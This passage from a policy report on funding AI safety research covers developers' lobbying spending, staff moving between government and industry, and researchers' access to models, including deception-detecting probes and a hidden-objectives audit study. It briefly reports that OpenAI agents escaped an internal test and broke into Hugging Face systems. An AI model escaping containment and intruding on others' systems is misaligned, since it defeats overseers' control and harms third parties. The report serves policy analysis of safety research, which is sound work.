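Commenters would also need more than a list of weights. The sponsor could publish how a dozen invented entries of different kinds, including one that does nothing and one that refuses everything, would score under the draft. For the two entries in the example above, the sponsor would report that the winner changes when the weight on safety falls below 0.57, so even someone who knows nothing about AI could ask why the sponsor had chosen 0.55.

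## What frontier developers bring to every instrument: money, expertise and control of models

Frontier developers have staff who understand the newest models, the freedom to experiment on those models, and the money to press their case in Washington. These advantages help them whether the government pays through a tax credit, a grant or a prize. For example, a university group that objects to a prize's draft criteria may have to show that the proposed test misses a real danger, which requires people who understand the newest models and permission to experiment on them.

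### What the companies spend on lobbying

Companies that employ federal lobbyists have to report their spending every quarter. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September 2026, more than any other big technology company. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives record figures for both Anthropic and OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), which relays an article in The Verge, gives typical figures for Google and Microsoft. The earlier totals come from Quiver Quantitative (2026) for Meta and PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) for Anthropic and OpenAI.

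| Company | July–September 2026 | Earlier in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9m | $7.08m (January–March) |
| Google | Usually more than $3m a quarter | Same |
| Anthropic | $2.11m | $3.53m (January–June) |
| Microsoft | At least $2m in every quarter since 2021 | Same |
| OpenAI | $1.53m | $2.22m (January–June) |

Other published totals for AI companies' lobbying can differ. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a definition of lobbying from tax law. That makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the others, but it does not obviously explain why two sums of the same reports would differ. Double counting might explain the gap, because outside lobbying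 firms file their own reports of payments that a company's total should already include. OpenAI paid four such firms $330,000 in the first quarter, according to the Revolving Door Project.

The companies' lobbying spending is small compared with what they could gain. OpenAI spent $3.75 million on all its federal lobbying in nine months. The change it wants in the rule on rented computers could bring it up to $140 million a year for each $1 billion of qualifying rent. If the gain were $140 million, spending the whole $3.75 million on that rule would break even in the first year if it raised the chance of success by about three percentage points.

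### What a lobbying report leaves out

In its quarterly lobbying report, a company lists, for each general subject such as taxation or science, the bills and issues it lobbied on, the agencies it contacted and its lobbyists' former government jobs. It gives its total spending but does not have to break that down by issue. It also does not have to state whether it supported a bill, what it asked for or which official it met.

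The table lists the items closest to research funding in the 2026 lobbying reports of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Company and quarter | Closest items |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | The 2027 federal budget, including "DoE Genesis Funding" |
| Google, October–December 2025 | AI research, the CREATE AI Act, the TEST AI Act, "R&D Amortization" |
| Microsoft, April–June 2026 | "Appropriations", "basic research priorities", tax provisions of the 2025 tax law |
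| OpenAI, October–December 2025 | None more specific than "artificial intelligence" and "cloud computing and infrastructure" |

None of the four reports mentions the research credit, either Senate prize bill, or funding for safety research. Genesis is an Energy Department programme for using AI in science. R&D amortisation rules determine how quickly companies may deduct research costs and are separate from the credit. The CREATE AI Act would give researchers a permanent national computing resource, and the TEST AI Act concerns government facilities for testing AI systems, so both could affect safety research.

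Microsoft listed NSF, NIST and the White House science office among the bodies it contacted about science policy, including basic research priorities. That description could cover a request for either more or less safety research. Anthropic listed the Treasury among its contacts but reported no lobbying on tax, so readers can't tell what they discussed.

Lehane asked the White House science office to widen the chips tax credit, but OpenAI's lobbying report for that quarter has no entry for tax. The omission may be legal, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts written comments in a public proceeding, replies to an agency's published request for views, and what people say as members of a federal advisory committee. The Act also generally does not cover conversations with career staff at the research agencies. A developer could therefore comment on a Treasury rule, sit on a panel that sets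 research priorities and telephone an NSF programme officer without reporting any of these as a lobbying contact. The 2025 order on grants may slightly increase disclosure, because the disclosure rules cover many of the political appointees to whom it gave power.

A *Lobbying Report* (2026) signed by Jeffrey H. Starr describes lobbying of Congress on 2027 funding for "AI alignment & AI control research" and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The filer's stated concerns include "uncontrolled superintelligence", and its lobbyists included two former members of Congress. Groups that want more safety research can also hire well-connected lobbyists, but they have to raise the money first.

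### Political money on both sides

Developers disagree about regulation, and their money has gone to opposing sides in the 2026 elections. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that one super PAC, Leading the Future, had raised more than $100 million. Its funders included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

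The super PAC Leading the Future generally opposes AI regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of a New York bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and disclose serious incidents. An affiliated group, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal AI law that would override state laws. Meta set up two super PACs of its own, one of which promised to spend tens of millions of dollars on state candidates friendly to AI.

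Anthropic has funded the other side. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former representatives, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, lead it. Carson also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that proposed the 25% safety credit, and Stewart is one of the lobbyists named in the report Starr signed. The credit was proposed almost a year before Anthropic's gift, so the gift can't have prompted it. Still, a developer that could claim the credit now helps fund a political group whose leaders have also sought public money for safety research, and Congress should know that when it hears from them.

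AI companies that disagree over regulation may still agree on subsidies. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told the Financial Times that the industry's lobbying was as much about winning government support as about deterring regulation, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI and Anthropic could back opposing candidates and still both want cheaper computing or a broad definition of safety research. They would be more likely to disagree over details, such as whether a tax credit should require a published safety policy, which some companies already have.

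### Expertise, and the people who carry it

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that nearly 70% of people who completed AI doctorates in 2020 went into industry, compared with 21% in 2004. An agency that needs someone to draft a call for proposals or judge a prize is therefore recruiting from a field where most new specialists go to work for companies. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society.

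Hiring specialists would close only part of the gap, because officials would still lack what developers' staff know about their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled internal test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Officials planning research on the control of AI agents would want to study that incident in detail, and OpenAI presumably has the fullest record of what its agents did. Officials could get that record only if OpenAI chose to share it or a law required it to.

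People who move between government and industry take some of this knowledge and their contacts with them. Tony Samp advised Senator Martin Heinrich. He later became head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, where his clients included OpenAI (PYMNTS, *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, 2025). ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists him as a lobbyist in an engagement whose filings mentioned the CREATE AI Act of 2023, which Heinrich sponsored. Samp would have known the senator's office and perhaps the thinking behind the bill. But Heinrich already supported the bill, so lobbying on it is weak evidence that OpenAI changed anyone's mind.

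Google's lobbyists on the CREATE AI and TEST AI Acts included a former legislative-affairs official at the Department of Homeland Security who had also worked for Senator Mark Warner. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024.

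Michael Kratsios worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, before he led the White House science office. That office helps set research priorities for the whole government each year, so his appointment could affect far more grants than a seat on a review panel. His experience may have made him better at the job. None of these moves is evidence of a favour to a former or future employer, and a government that refused to hire anyone from the AI industry would find it very hard to test the industry's models.

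### Which studies need the developer's permission

A researcher can study a model through the public product, through special access, by examining its internal workings, or by examining how the developer trained it. The internal workings include weights, which are the numbers set by training, and activations, which are the numbers the model computes from the weights as it processes a particular text. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that a thorough audit requires more than a model's outputs.

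| What the researcher can use | Studies it allows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Testing for false, biased or dangerous answers; trying jailbreaks | The developer, through its terms of service |
| Special access through the developer's systems | Testing a model before release or without some of its safeguards | The developer, usually case by case |
| Weights and activations | Looking for internal signs of deception; altering the model to test an explanation | The developer, unless it has published the weights |
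| Training records | Finding out why a model deceives; checking whether it saw the test questions in training | The developer, in nearly every case |

The deception detector from earlier sections might need all four. Researchers could start with the public product and give the model a reason to lie about something they can check. They might then ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards, to see whether the safeguards were hiding the behaviour. To build the detector, they could record the model's activations during honest and deceptive answers and train a small program, called a probe, to distinguish the two. If the model later stopped lying, they would want the training records, which might show whether the developer had removed the tendency or only taught the model to pass that test.

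An experiment led by Anthropic illustrates how much access to a model can matter. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Four teams and one artificial flaw are too few to establish a success rate, and some of the successful teams' clues came from the model's behaviour. But the experiment suggests that having only ordinary access was a serious disadvantage on the kind of problem a public safety programme would want to fund.

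### Legal risk and current terms

Even testing a public product is risky for researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that companies' terms of service often prohibit things safety testers have to do, such as trying to obtain harmful answers. Companies can suspend the accounts of testers who do this, and testers may also fear a lawsuit. Some companies run programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these an inadequate substitute for independent access because they are underfunded, admit too narrow a range of people and depend on the companies' incentives.

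"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would also protect them from losing their accounts. A university or another independent body could decide who qualifies, and suspended researchers could appeal. The technical safe harbour matters more to most academics, because a suspension stops their work at once, even if nobody sues.

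OpenAI and Anthropic have since offered outside researchers free credits for using their models. The credits reduce costs, but they cover only the ordinary interface and do not include access to the weights. For more sensitive work, companies choose the users. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives access to its most advanced cyber models to organisations with "verified cyber defense responsibilities", according to a letter to congressional leaders (Lehane, 2026). A hospital's security team would fit that description more easily than a university group that wants to measure how well the model can carry out attacks. Caution is reasonable with a tool that could help criminals, but the rule also lets OpenAI decide who can check its claims about the model.

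Government testers have had wider access. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and covered the institute's own work, not university research funded by NSF grants.

### What control of access does under each instrument

A developer claiming a tax credit can study its own model without anyone's permission. Its staff can record activations and inspect the training data, and it can include their wages in the claim. A start-up doing similar research could also claim the credit, but it might have to use a model whose internals it couldn't inspect. A safety credit would therefore be easiest to claim for research that only developers can do, and outsiders couldn't repeat that research to check it.

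Reviewers usually consider whether a project is feasible, so before applying for a grant, a team without access to a closed model has to get a promise of access from the developer or choose a question that doesn't require it. Even if the developer agrees, the team could lose access later, just as a laboratory with an earmark could. The developer may also replace the model during the grant, and a three-year grant may outlast several models.

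Unequal access to a model can decide who wins a prize. If a developer enters a contest to detect deception in its own model, it can use the model's activations while its rivals see only the answers. The sponsor can prevent this by giving every team the same access, much as the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge gave finalists equal credits for commercial models. It could also test entries on models that no entrant built. But if the contest concerns the newest commercial models, the sponsor has to negotiate with their developers before it announces the rules. A developer could agree to a jailbreak contest but refuse one that required its training records.

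### Legal protection, open models and public computers

Legal protection would cost little and would help with the first kind of access. Congress could require developers to offer both of the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues propose, or make them a condition of any safety credit or donation to a public research fund. The main difficulty is distinguishing researchers from people who claim to be testing a model but want its help with a crime. An independent body could check identities and research plans, although it would need staff and a quick way to settle disputes.

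Protection from copyright law would not achieve much by itself. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from the law's ban on bypassing technical locks so they could test AI systems for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office recommended against it, largely because the barriers came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from the copyright rule. That reasoning supports the Longpre proposal's emphasis on accounts.

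Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make researchers less dependent on developers. Researchers can record activations, remove safeguards and repeat one another's experiments. The developer cannot take back a downloaded copy, so a grant holder can use it until the project ends. OpenAI and Meta have both published such models. Criminals can also download them and remove the safeguards just as easily. Developers still choose which models to publish, and they usually withhold the training data. A detector that works on an open model may fail on a more capable closed one, and outsiders would not be able to test it there.

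Open models also need expensive computers. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. A laboratory would need at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. If each chip cost $3 an hour to rent, ten would cost about $21,600 a month, before any retraining.

Public computing is meant to cover this cost. In 2024, NSF began piloting a resource that gives researchers computing time, data and access to models, and the CREATE AI Act would make it permanent. Legis1 calls the resource a consistent priority for Anthropic, and Google and the filer in Starr's report both lobbied on the bill. Their interest is understandable, since the resource could train researchers whom the companies later hire and could make others less dependent on the companies.

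Companies can shape such a resource by choosing what to donate. For the pilot, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model credits for work on safety, evaluation and social effects, while Anthropic offered Claude to up to ten researchers working on climate change. Both gifts were useful, but a university team that wanted to test Claude for deception would not have qualified for Anthropic's. If Congress paid for access, the agency could decide which subjects to support, provided the companies were willing to sell it on terms that allowed the research.

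In his letter of May 2026, OpenAI's Lehane urged Congress to secure a different kind of public computing, which he called "strategic compute". It would include chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that the government could use to run frontier models. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and argued that new computing capacity takes much longer to build than new models. His example was Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a government supercomputer ran OpenAI's o3 model for national security research.

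The letter makes a reasonable case for defence, and the government would control the capacity, but the letter does not mention independent safety research. A system built to run finished commercial models for officials would create demand for OpenAI's products, while a system for safety research would also need to let outsiders inspect models, retrain them and publish the results. The same chips could do both jobs, but the contracts and security rules might allow only the first. Owning the computers might not give a government the right to show a university researcher a model's activations.

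Congress could reserve a share of the time for outside safety research and require any company whose model runs there to allow inspection under agreed security rules. Developers might refuse, or offer only older models. The government would have more bargaining power before signing the contracts, when a company that wanted the sale would have a reason to accept the condition.

The government could also compel access by law. According to Tech Policy Press (2026), the draft Great American AI Act would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the act's rules. Outsiders would then regularly examine the developers' systems, but this would not help a grant holder unless the law also let independent researchers use the auditors' findings or apply for similar access. The accord that six technology companies signed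 at the White House in September 2026 also provides for outside audits, but the companies entered it voluntarily, and President Trump called it only "morally binding".
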